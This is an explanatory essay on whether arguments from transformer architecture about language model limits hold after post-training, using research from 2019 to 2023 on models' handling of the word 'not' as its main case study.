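# Do arguments from architecture about the limits of language models survive post-training?

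## What is an argument from architecture, and what does post-training change?

An argument from architecture is an inference from a language model's design, or from the way it computes, to something it will be unable to do. Researchers and critics have made many such arguments, including a well-documented one about the word "not". Language models handled the word badly in tests from 2019 on, and many people expected the problem to last because they attributed it to the design. To judge such a forecast, readers need to know roughly what the design is and what developers do to a model between its first training and its release, since a forecast can be right about the model after its first training and wrong about the version that is released.

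### How a transformer handles a sentence

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes some text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. In the book's example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the new input is "So long and thanks for all", and the model now gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

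Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights.

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English text splits mostly into whole words, but a 12-word German title in Jurafsky and Martin splits into 27 tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The phrase "So long and thanks for" becomes five vectors in a row.

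The row passes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, set out the arithmetic. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

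$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each key vector. At position $i$, the head adds up the values $v_j$, weighted by these shares, and multiplies the sum by one more matrix. For example, a head at "for" might put most of its weight on "thanks" and so copy information about thanking into the last position. Several heads run in parallel, and the layer adds their results to the vector already at that position.

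The other part of the layer, the MLP, transforms the vector at each position independently of the others. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets the negative numbers to zero and multiplies the result by another matrix. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at "for" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. This whole computation, called a forward pass, yields one token and uses the same number of layers for a hard question as for an easy one.

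### How developers train it

The weights start out random, and Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, describes how training improves them. Given "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…", a good model should rate "deserved" far above "grapes". A separate program, the optimizer, compares the model's prediction with the word that came next in the text and adjusts the weights to give that word a higher probability. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining.

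A base model continues text, which is different from answering a question. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), Kelsey Piper gave the base version of GPT-2, an old and small model, the prompt "who was the president in 1880". It continued the sentence with made-up details about a politician's career. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, calls this condition "knowledge without behavior".

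Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights and changes the data, the objective or both. Instruction tuning usually comes first. It keeps the next-word objective, as *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out, but applies it to a much smaller set of curated dialogues in which a user asks for something and an assistant responds well.

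Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does change the training objective. Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner describe the procedure in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). People rank several responses to the same prompt. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses by how much people would like them. Then they adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses.

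The remaining stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives the settings for one small open model, OLMo 2 1B. At each step, the model writes 16 responses to each of 48 prompts, a program scores them, and the update makes the responses that scored better than others in their group more likely. The model learns from these scores and is not given correct texts to imitate.

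Post-training uses far fewer tokens than pretraining. For the Olmo 3 family of models, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at 45 billion tokens and pretraining at 5.93 trillion, a ratio of less than one percent. The difference in time is smaller. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days of base training and 9 of post-training. The effect of post-training can be larger than its share of tokens or time would suggest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

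### Three claims inside one "cannot"

"Language models cannot do this" may mean that no setting of the weights would do the task, which is a claim about expressivity. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes results of this type as properties of the function class, independent of training. The statement may also mean that training on realistic data will not find weights that do the task, which is a claim about learnability. Or it may mean only that the trained model does not do the task when asked, which is a claim about behaviour.

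If no setting of a model's weights lets it do a task, training cannot make it do the task. But a model's failure at a task does not show that no such weights exist, though people often infer this. A model can fail at something its weights would support, and training can miss weights that exist. Both can happen with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits, say eight of them, contains an odd number of ones.

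Weights for this exist, and in the plain design above one can simply write them down. Let one attention head at the last position spread its weight evenly over all eight bits. Its output is the share of ones, which gives the count $c$. The MLP now has to turn $c$ into 1 when it is odd and 0 when it is even, and a zigzag will do:

$$f(c) = r(c) - 2r(c-1) + 2r(c-2) - \dots - 2r(c-7), \qquad r(x) = \max(0, x)$$

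Setting negative numbers to zero is the very operation an MLP has available, so eight internal units are enough.

However, when Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson trained four-layer transformers on parity in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), training did not find this solution or any other. With 65,536 training examples of eight bits, accuracy on the training examples stayed between 49.7 and 59.1 percent across five runs, where chance is 50 percent. Only 256 different eight-bit strings exist, so the networks saw the same ones many times. The researchers attributed the failure to optimization. Flipping any single bit flips the answer, and Hahn and Rofin had argued in 2024 that weights computing such a sensitive function sit in sharp, isolated spots that training is unlikely to find.

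A model that is capable of a task may still not do it. A base model asked whether 10110100 has an odd number of ones may well respond with a second quiz question, because questions often follow questions on web pages. Finished products can also fail at tasks they are capable of, though in a subtler way. Altabaa and colleagues also tested five large pretrained models on parity, describing the task in ordinary English with three solved examples. They ran the models with and without reasoning, which here means writing a chain of thought, intermediate text that a model produces before its answer and can read back as it goes on. Without reasoning, none of the models solved the task at 128 bits, but GPT-5 solved it with reasoning on. Evidently GPT-5's weights were good enough for parity, but whether it solved the task depended on how it was asked.

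A chatbot's failure at a task does not necessarily reflect a flaw in its design. In the same tests, the large models with reasoning off failed to track whether a long string held more ones than zeros, but the four-layer networks, which are also transformers, learned that task at every length up to 256.

Claims about learnability also depend on the training used. Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers learned to tell whether a graph contains a given edge when training marked every edge, but not when it marked only the final answer. Expressivity results don't depend on training, and perhaps for that reason theorists have produced far more of them. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) calls much of the work "largely detached from learnability". Achieving what theory shows is possible can take a long time. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, count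 about 33 years from the 1989 theorem that neural networks can represent any continuous function to the release of ChatGPT.

### Theorems, circuits and "it only predicts the next word"

Some arguments from architecture are formal theorems about an idealized transformer, typically one with a fixed number of layers and heads, inputs of any length, and numbers whose precision grows slowly with that length. These theorems establish that no such transformer can do certain tasks, often by showing that a limited type of logic circuit can imitate it. The proof covers every setting of the weights, so training cannot remove the limit. However, the proof concerns inputs that grow without bound, while real models have a maximum length, and many of the proofs concern a single forward pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta call it a central challenge to relate such results to the behaviour of real trained models.

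Other arguments rest on mechanistic accounts, in which researchers trace what a trained model's attention heads and MLPs compute. The best-known example is the induction head, a circuit spanning two attention layers that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Researchers have found this circuit in pretrained models of many sizes. Someone might infer that a model will make mistakes wherever the earlier text is misleading. The evidence for such a claim is more direct than a theorem's because it comes from a real model, but it concerns only one set of weights. More training can strengthen the circuit, weaken it or build another that overrides it.

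The most common argument is informal. In The Atlantic in June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper wrote that language models produce text by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". This mostly describes what the models were trained to do, though people usually offer it as a description of how they work. Architecture and training objective can vary independently, since one can train a transformer on another objective or train another architecture on next-word prediction. Millière and Buckner accordingly list architecture and learning objective as separate kinds of evidence.

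Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, show why the separation matters. Their task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several arms run out from a central node, and the model must write the path from the center to a given node at the end of one arm. This is easy to do by working backwards from the goal. But during next-word training, the model sees the correct path so far at every step, so it learns to find each later step by looking up the one edge that leads on from the current node. This shortcut doesn't help with the first step, the only one that involves a choice, and once the model has learned the shortcut, little training signal is left to teach that step. Transformers failed the task completely, and so did Mamba, which has a quite different architecture. Training the model to predict several future tokens without seeing the correct ones fixed the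 problem in some settings. Researchers who tested only transformers could easily have attributed the failure to attention when the training objective was at fault.

Does the informal argument hold, then, as an argument about the objective? Piper's reply to Harper was that next-word prediction is merely the first stage of training. One of The Argument's readers objected that a model is a next-token predictor at every stage, and that later training only shifts the predictions. The reader has a point about the output. A post-trained transformer still returns a probability for each possible next token. But that format excludes almost nothing. By the chain rule of probability, for any source of text whatever,

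$$P(r_1, \dots, r_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(r_i \mid r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

The phrase "predicts the next word" applies as well to a mathematician dictating a proof as to a parrot. Any limit here has to come from what training puts into the weights, which the phrase doesn't describe.

Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) argues that a model's training objective does not reveal how the model makes its predictions. He cites a study in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is almost purely a next-token task. They found that Claude tracks the position in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares quantities by rotating those curves. Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for inferring a system's limits from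 a low-level description of it without further investigation, as in claiming that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a set of hammers striking strings. Grzankowski's *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) adds that the label "next-token predictor" cannot explain differences between the models it describes, such as why one is good on baseball history but bad on whisking an egg.

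### What post-training can reach

Post-training changes a model's weights, so it can alter any circuit that a mechanistic account describes. It makes the model answer a question by default instead of continuing the text. It also largely determines whether the model writes a chain of thought before answering. By varying only the post-training, Ettinger and colleagues turned the same Olmo 3 base into two models, one that writes a long stretch of reasoning before it answers and one that answers immediately.

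Post-training usually doesn't change the number of layers in a forward pass, the arithmetic of attention, or the program that cuts text into tokens (the tokenizer). A word that was a single token in pretraining is still a single token afterwards, and the model still gets no direct record of its letters. Theorems about a single forward pass therefore remain true of a post-trained model. But they may no longer matter for its answers, because a model that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning before answering has run its layers a thousand times.

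Reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", as *What Broke & Why* puts it. If a model never finds a working method, none of its answers are rewarded and there is nothing to strengthen. Developers deal with this by giving the model examples of working methods. The Olmo team put worked reasoning into the instruction-tuning examples, and some of it into the last part of base training, so a "base" model of this kind has already been trained on some of what post-training is meant to teach.

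## Why did researchers think language models could not learn the word "not"?

The first evidence came from BERT, a transformer that Google released in October 2018. BERT learned to fill in blanks using the words on both sides of each gap, whereas chatbots predict the next word. It had only been pretrained, not trained to prefer true statements. Researchers tested what it had learned by giving it sentences with a word missing and looking at which words it rated as probable.

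### The first tests

In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tested BERT on sentences using 18 nouns from a 1983 psychology experiment on people. Each noun appeared in a plain sentence and a negated one, both with a true and a false ending, such as "A robin is a [bird/tree]" and "A robin is not a [bird/tree]". In every plain sentence, BERT rated the true ending as more probable. In every negated sentence, it rated the false ending as more probable, as did a version with three times as many weights. The larger version's top five predictions after "A robin is not a" were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

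She also tried 16 sentence frames from a later human study, some of which sounded like things people would say. One was "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very...", with "easy" and "difficult" as the endings. In the natural negated sentences, the larger BERT gave the true ending the higher probability every time, and the smaller one did so in 87.5 percent of cases. In stilted ones, such as a sentence denying that vitamins are very good, both again scored zero. Ettinger guessed that the training text contained more statements like the natural ones. BERT may therefore have learned some common phrases without learning how "not" works in general, but its failure was less uniform than the robin sentences suggest.

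People's brain responses show a similar pattern. The 1983 study measured the N400, an electrical brain response that comes about 400 milliseconds after a word and reflects how expected the word was. After "A robin is not a", the N400 indicated that people expected "bird" more than "tree". Ettinger chose the sentences partly for this reason. People can learn what "not" means, so a quick expectation that ignores the word is weak evidence that a system can't learn it.

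In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019), Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze of LMU Munich ran a much larger test. They started with LAMA, a collection of facts with a word left out, such as "The theory of relativity was developed by...". They inserted "not" into the templates by hand, which gave 42,867 negated sentences, and compared each model's ranking of possible answers with and without it. For most groups of facts, the correlation between the two rankings was above 0.85, where 1 means an identical order. The larger BERT model gave "fly" a higher probability after "Birds cannot" than after "Birds can". As a check, they swapped the subject of a sentence instead, for example Newton for Einstein. For most groups of facts, this changed BERT's ranking more than inserting "not" did.

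Recurrent networks failed too, so the cause wasn't specific to the transformer. Two of the five models tested were versions of ELMo, a recurrent network that reads text one word at a time and has no attention layers. In every group of facts, adding "not" changed ELMo's rankings less than it changed those of the three transformers. In the largest group, about 20,000 facts, the top answer stayed the same for 79 and 89 percent of queries with the two ELMo models, compared with 45 percent with the larger BERT.

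Kassner and Schütze also tested whether BERT could learn "not" from text where the word was common. They trained a new BERT on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. The language had 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposite adjectives, so that if "x is good" was true, so was "x is not bad". For 70 percent of the subjects, the training text contained every true sentence. For the rest, it contained only the positive sentences or only the negative ones, and the model had to infer the others. BERT filled in about 90 percent of the blanks correctly in sentences it had seen, but only 20 percent in new ones.

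Then they fine-tuned BERT on sentences labelled true or false, where a false sentence was a true one with "not" added or removed. It classified every new sentence correctly. "BERT easily learns negation if supervision is available, but fails without it," they wrote.

The two scores come from different tasks, since a classifier chooses between two answers and a blank can take any word. The artificial language was also tiny. Still, the fine-tuned network had the same transformer layers as the one that failed, so weights that handle "not" correctly in this language exist, and training on labelled examples finds them. This is in tension with Kassner and Schütze's conclusion that "further architectural innovations in deep learning seem necessary" for models to deal with facts and logic. They argued that sentences with similar internal representations can differ sharply in truth, as when Newton's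 year of birth is off by one. The fine-tuning result suggests that a change in training might have been enough, at least for "not".

### What researchers blamed

By 2023, researchers had put forward four main explanations. None of them picks out attention, the MLPs or any other part of the transformer.

Ettinger blamed the training objective. She argued that people process language to work out meaning and judge truth, whereas a language model learns whichever cues best predict the missing word, and "not" is often a poor cue. Few words are likely after "A robin is a", but almost any noun could follow "A robin is not a", so a model gains little from learning what "not" rules out. This reasoning is strongest when the missing word comes directly after the negated verb. "Not" can be quite informative about later text. For example, a character who doesn't like to sail is less likely to buy a boat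 in the next chapter.

Another explanation, which predates the transformer, concerns word association. Many language systems represent words by the contexts they occur in, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors. *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives* (Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that this makes logical negation difficult, because a predicate and its negation tend to occur in very similar contexts. *Beyond Distributional Hypothesis* (Jang, Mtumbuka and Lukasiewicz, 2022) applied the argument to BERT and related models. "Boy" and "girl" both fit a sentence about a little child cuddling a teddy bear, and a negated sentence likewise has almost the same surroundings as the original. Jang and colleagues argued that a model that learns from text alone cannot effectively learn the difference. They too blamed the objective, and they proposed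 adding a training task without changing the architecture.

Their experiments also gave reason to doubt that bigger models would help. On 3,360 negated queries, the large versions of three models gave a known wrong answer about 1.5 times as often as the small versions. For BERT, the rate rose from 9.6 to 13.3 percent.

The word-association argument works best for older systems that store one fixed vector per word. In a transformer, attention can carry information about "not" into the vectors of other words. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (Kletz, Amsili and Candito, 2024) cites work from 2020 that detected traces of negation in the vectors of the negated verb, its subject and its object. The models therefore encoded information about the negation, but researchers still had to explain why it had so little effect on the models' predictions.

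Kassner and Schütze suspected that the training data was the cause, because people seldom write negated facts. Someone who gives their date of birth, for example, has no reason to list the dates on which they were not born. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, ran a negation detector over millions of English sentences. They found negation in 27 to 30 percent of sentences in conversations and 28 percent in books, but only 9 percent in Wikipedia. Negation is therefore common in English, but much less so in the encyclopedic prose from which a model learns most of its facts. Rarity cannot fully explain the failure, however, because BERT also failed on new sentences in the artificial language, where half the text was negative.

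Hossain and colleagues found a related problem in the data that researchers used to train models for specific tasks. They examined three collections of sentence pairs that test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from the other. Between 48 and 76 percent of the negations they sampled made no difference to the right answer, so a model could do well while ignoring them. They then wrote new pairs by adding "not" to the main verb. Transformers did poorly on these, and on the hardest collection they still did poorly after training on some of the new pairs. The researchers concluded that transformers "may be unable to learn the intricacies of negation", wording that attributes the problem to the architecture. But they had made only 1,500 new pairs for each collection, so their results don't show whether the cause was the architecture or too little training.

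The remaining explanation is that preprocessing removed "not". Programmers have long removed very common words, called stop words, before analyzing a text, on the theory that words like "the" and "with" carry little content. Nothman, Qin and Yurchak (2018), in *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages*, compared 52 English lists and found that most of them include "not". A program that uses such a list will treat "good" and "not good" as the same. Some older systems had this fault, but it can't explain BERT's behaviour. If "not" had been deleted before the sentence reached BERT, BERT would have given the same answers with and without it, but over half of its top answers in the largest group of facts changed.

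### Were the tests fair?

Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) suggested in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* that a small test set had made BERT look worse than it was. They expanded Ettinger's 18 simple sentence pairs to about 750, once with templates and once with the help of GPT-3. Adding "not" changed the smaller BERT's top answer in 17 percent of the original pairs, 54 percent of the template pairs and 36 percent of the GPT-3 pairs. This shows that BERT reacted to the word more often than people had thought, but not that it reacted correctly, since a changed answer can still be false. For example, going from "A robin is a bird" to "A robin is not a robin" counts as a change.

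Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, objected to the test sentences themselves. Someone might write "Birds cannot fly" about ostriches, or in a dialogue where the next speaker replies that they can. People rarely write that birds cannot breastfeed, although it is true. A model that completes "Birds cannot" with "fly" may therefore be making a sensible guess about what people write. Human readers assume a setting such as a biology lesson, where only true statements are acceptable, but the sentence itself doesn't specify that setting.

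They supplied the context instead. A typical item reads "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail. However, she does like to...", and the one clearly wrong answer is "sail". They made the test harder by choosing verbs to which the model gave a high probability for a person with that name and job. For comparison, they used sentences in which Jessica tries to sail as often as possible, so repeating the verb is fine. Their best model was a version of RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT, trained further on 315,000 sentences from Wikipedia. It repeated the verb in about 8 percent of cases after a negation and about 52 percent without one. When the second sentence was about somebody else (Cleopatra), so that the negation no longer applied, the RoBERTa models repeated the verb about 86 percent of the time.

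All but two of the models showed some sensitivity to negation, and Gubelmann and Handschuh thought it justified to say that the best one understood negation. But putting an irrelevant remark about the weather between the two sentences raised its error rate to 30 percent. When the forbidden verb was the one to which the further-trained large BERT assigned the highest probability, the model repeated it in almost 40 percent of cases.

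Kletz and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and found that the comparison was flawed because the positive and negative sentences differed in more than the negation. The positive one had "tries to sail as often as possible", while the negative one had "doesn't like to sail". Small words also had large effects. When the second sentence contained "really does like to", the large BERT repeated the forbidden verb 96 percent of the time.

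They built a stricter version from items such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to...", and kept only those in which the model's top answer repeated the verb. Then they changed one thing at a time. A model that handles "not" correctly should stop repeating the verb when one sentence is negative, but keep repeating it when both are negative or when the only change is an added "very". The table gives the percentage of items in which each model stopped repeating the verb.

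| Change | Should the model stop? | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" in the first sentence | Yes | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| "Not" in the second sentence | Yes | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| "Not" in both sentences | No | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| "Very" in the second sentence | No | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

Adding "not" hardly changed the smaller BERT's predictions. It did change the larger one's when it was in the second sentence, but adding "very" had almost the same effect, so the model was probably reacting to any extra word. Only RoBERTa-large behaved roughly as it should, but its top answer was still the forbidden verb in 17 percent of items with "not" in the first sentence and 35 percent with "not" in the second.

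This comparison is evidence against an architectural explanation. RoBERTa-large has essentially the same design as BERT-large and is about the same size. Its developers mainly changed the training, running it for longer and on far more text. If the design had prevented BERT-large from using "not", it should have prevented RoBERTa-large too.

In tests of negated facts by Jang and colleagues, though, RoBERTa-large gave a known wrong answer to 15.7 percent of queries, slightly more than BERT-large. A plausible reason, which Kletz and colleagues also mention, is that a well-learned fact can override the negation. The model can complete a sentence about robins using its strong association between "robin" and "bird", but it has no such association between Jessica and sailing, so it has to use what the text says about her.

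### The forecast of May 2023

Quanta Magazine brought the problem to a wider public with *Chatbots Don’t Know What Stuff Isn’t*, published on May 12, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to its subtitle, language models still struggled with negation, and this was "unlikely to change anytime soon". The article drew on all four explanations but relied mainly on word association. It said that models learn that "rose" often appears with "flower", and that "it's impossible to learn what 'not' is this way".

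The claim of impossibility may be correct for a table of which words tend to appear together, since such a table would not show what "not" does to a sentence. But a transformer isn't such a table. Kassner and Schütze had shown in 2019 that a transformer could learn a simple form of negation from labelled examples, and by 2023 chatbots were also going through post-training. So the claim gave little support to a forecast about chatbots.

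The researchers whom Quanta Magazine interviewed were more careful. Ettinger said that failures on negation had stayed fairly consistent as models grew. She said "we can't actually guarantee" that more processing power and data would lead to chatbots that master negation, and suspected that this would require moving away from predicting words. Kassner doubted that more data and larger models would be enough and expected progress to slow, but admitted that she would never have imagined the gains of the previous few years. Lukasiewicz said that the way language models learn does not naturally solve the problem, and that the important thing was to find ways to solve it. He and Jang hoped that training on images and sound as well as text would help. Ettinger, Kassner and Lukasiewicz were all talking about what a certain kind of training would achieve, so their doubts did not rule out improvement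 through another kind.

The article's examples were mixed. When asked which animals have wings but don't have paws or lay eggs, Google's chatbot Bard answered that there were none. ChatGPT correctly named bats, but added flying squirrels and flying lemurs, which have no wings. When Kassner told ChatGPT that Alice was not born in Germany and asked whether she was born in Hamburg, it replied that it didn't know.

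The article also acknowledged that larger models might eventually learn negation by themselves. It reported that ChatGPT already handled negation better than earlier models, as Jang and Lukasiewicz had found in March of that year. Jang called this quite surprising, because the basic way of learning had not changed, and thought human feedback was the likely cause.

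## Was it scale, data, instruction tuning or human feedback that reduced the failures?

Human feedback was only one of several things that had changed since BERT. GPT-3, which OpenAI developed into its chatbots, has 175 billion weights, about 500 times as many as the larger version of BERT, and it learned from far more text. OpenAI then added instruction tuning and, later, RLHF. The models were still transformers, so if any of these changes produced the improvement, a new architecture wasn't necessary. Studies from 2021 to 2023 tested these changes, often two at a time, on models that are now several generations old.

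### Larger models did worse at first

Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, found that the failures got worse as models got larger. (This is Joel Jang, not the Myeongjun Jang who spoke to Quanta Magazine.) They took 300 examples from each of nine test sets and gave each example to the models with two prompts. One prompt asked for the correct answer to a question or a natural ending to a story, and the other asked for an incorrect answer or an unnatural ending. They tested GPT-3 in four sizes, from 350 million weights to 175 billion, and a similar family of models called OPT.

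Larger models did better on the ordinary prompts but did worse on the reversed prompts in all nine test sets. Researchers call this decline with size inverse scaling. The average of the two scores stayed near 50 percent at every size, as one would expect from a model that gives the same answer to both prompts and so gets one right and one wrong.

Three 13-year-olds answered part of the test, and even with the best method for improving them, the models scored 31 points lower on average. But the reversed prompts used "incorrect", "inappropriate" or "unnatural" and never "not", so the study tested whether a model can follow an unusual instruction, which is related to negation but not the same.

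The researchers conjectured that pretraining text is so heavily skewed toward the ordinary prompts that the problem would be hard to solve without balancing positive and negative text, and they called that balancing practically infeasible. They expected large models to have particular trouble, because a model that predicts ordinary text very well might treat a rare negative word as a mistake.

A test called NeQA gave the same result with "not" itself. Two Stanford students entered it in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling*, the organizers' paper (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), explains that a rule adds "not" after "is" in a multiple-choice question, which swaps the right and wrong answers. A typical item asks what a beagle is not a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". People agreed with the intended answers 98 percent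 of the time.

Small models scored about 50 percent on NeQA, the level expected from random guessing. Many larger ones did worse, including GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and every series of models from Anthropic. Anthropic's models of every size also became less accurate during pretraining as they trained on more text.

### Why knowing more lowered the score

A score well below 50 percent on a two-choice test is odd, because a system that knew nothing would do better. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, explained it by splitting the task into answering the question and taking account of the negation. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy on the plain question, and $s$ the chance that "not" changes its answer as it should. When "not" has its proper effect, the model is right whenever it would have been right on the plain question. When it has no effect, the model answers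 the plain question, so it is right only if it would have got that question wrong. Together:

$$\text{accuracy} = s\,a + (1-s)(1-a)$$

Suppose a model answers 90 percent of plain questions correctly, and let $s$ be the share of questions on which adding "not" flips its answer. If the model always ignores "not", $s$ is 0 and it scores 10 percent on the negated questions. If $s$ is 0.9, it scores 0.81 + 0.01, or 82 percent. A model that guesses on the plain questions scores 50 percent on the negated ones whatever $s$ is.

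In the formula, more knowledge (a higher $a$) lowers the score if $s$ is below one half and raises it if $s$ is above one half. Larger models could therefore do worse on NeQA without getting any worse at negation, because they ignored "not" about as much as small models did but were better at the question without it. If $s$ rises at some larger size, the score recovers, and a graph of accuracy against size is U-shaped.

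Zhang and colleagues measured the two parts separately, using 100 questions from an enlarged NeQA. For the first part, they removed the negation from the questions, and GPT-3's accuracy rose fairly steadily with size, from 44 to 76 percent. For the second, they showed the model a sentence and its negation, such as "Child wants love" and "Child does not want love", and asked whether the two were the same or different. Even the largest GPT-3 got only 53 percent, while text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, got 95 percent.

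The formula explains the shape of the curves better than it predicts scores. Using the measured values for text-davinci-002, it predicts 85 percent on the negated questions, but the model scored 56. For its successor, text-davinci-003, it predicts 93 percent, but the model scored 71. This is likely because telling two sentences apart when they are side by side is easier than using "not" while answering a question. The actual scores imply that "not" had its proper effect about 57 percent of the time in the first model and 73 percent in the second. These figures are rough, since 100 questions leave a margin of error of several points either way. The researchers also picked the questions from groups where larger models did clearly better on the plain version, to make the trends easier to see.

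The trend also depended on the prompt. With the bare question, GPT-3's accuracy fell from 54 percent in the smallest version to 33 in the largest. With a hint to choose the wrong answer to the original question if there was a negation, accuracy fell from 55 percent to 35 and then rose to 51 as model size increased. A third prompt gave three solved examples with a chain of thought, each of which first answered the question without "not" and then took the other option. With these, accuracy rose from 48 percent in the smallest model to 65 in the largest. Because the examples set out every step, this prompt tests whether a model can follow a procedure for negation. Models from another company, AI21, benefited little from the examples, and the largest scored 51 percent.

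### Did enough scale fix it?

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the contest's tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion weights and was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. On six of the eleven tasks, performance fell as the models grew and then rose again. They concluded that one can't assume a downward trend will continue in larger models.

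NeQA was one of the six, but the recovery was weak. PaLM scored 43.7 percent with 1 billion weights, 46.3 with 8 billion, 29.0 with 62 billion and 40.0 with 540 billion. The largest model still did worse than the smallest, and worse than guessing. McKenzie and colleagues made the same point about several of the tasks that Wei and colleagues called U-shaped.

Adding a chain of thought made much more difference than increasing the model's size. Wei and colleagues put one solved example before each question, with or without the reasoning that led to its answer.

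| Weights in PaLM | Bare question | One example, answer only | Same example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 43.7 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| 8 billion | 46.3 | 54.7 | 52.7 |
| 62 billion | 29.0 | 32.7 | 69.3 |
| 540 billion | 40.0 | 61.7 | 89.0 |

PaLM had only been pretrained, but its largest version could answer nine in ten negated questions correctly if it wrote out some reasoning first. So neither its architecture nor its lack of post-training made the task impossible. Writing out reasoning did not help the two smallest versions. Scale therefore helped mainly by producing models that could use a chain of thought, and did little to improve the answers they gave without one.

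### More examples of "not"

Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of data, using versions of GPT-2 small enough for them to train further. They took sentences from film reviews and added a verdict to each, such as "This does suggest it is good." A small share of the verdicts contained "not", as in "This does not suggest it is bad." The researchers trained the models on this text by ordinary next-word prediction, then tested them on completing both kinds of verdict for other reviews.

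When one verdict in 10,000 contained "not", larger models did worse on the negated verdicts. At one in 1,000, performance fell and then rose as model size increased. At one in 100, larger models did better. Going through the text three times instead of once had a similar effect to adding negations. The architecture and the objective were the same throughout, so in this setting the number of negated examples decided whether scale helped or hurt. The researchers suggest this happens because training reduces the average error over all the text. A rare kind of sentence contributes little to that average, so the model learns it late.

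One percent is far from the balance between positive and negative text that Jang, Ye and Seo thought necessary. But every negated verdict had the same form, which is much easier to learn than negation in general. The model could also read the review and choose the word to match. In Kassner and Schütze's artificial language, BERT instead had to infer one sentence from another, and even an equal balance was not enough.

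### A penalty for repeating the denied fact

Two years before the Quanta Magazine article, Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, had improved BERT's handling of negated facts by changing how they trained it. They took sentences from Wikipedia and wrote a program to negate them. Each training example put the original and the negated version together, with a word missing from the second: "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___." If the first sentence is true, "soul" must be the wrong word for the gap. The training penalized the model according to the probability $p$ that it gave to this word:

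$$L = -\log(1 - p)$$

The penalty is about 2.3 when the model gives the denied word a probability of 0.9, and about 0.1 when the probability is 0.1. The original sentence has to be included because a negated sentence on its own may well be true. In the other half of the examples, the second sentence repeated the first, and the training kept BERT's predictions close to what they had been before. Each half had only 20,000 examples.

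Hosseini and colleagues then tested the model on Kassner and Schütze's negated facts, which they had not used in training. They counted how often BERT's top answer was exactly what the sentence denied. Averaged over four groups of facts, this error fell from 9 percent to 4 percent. BERT's accuracy on the plain facts hardly changed. As a control, they trained a version without the penalty, and its average error was 8 percent, so most of the gain came from the penalty.

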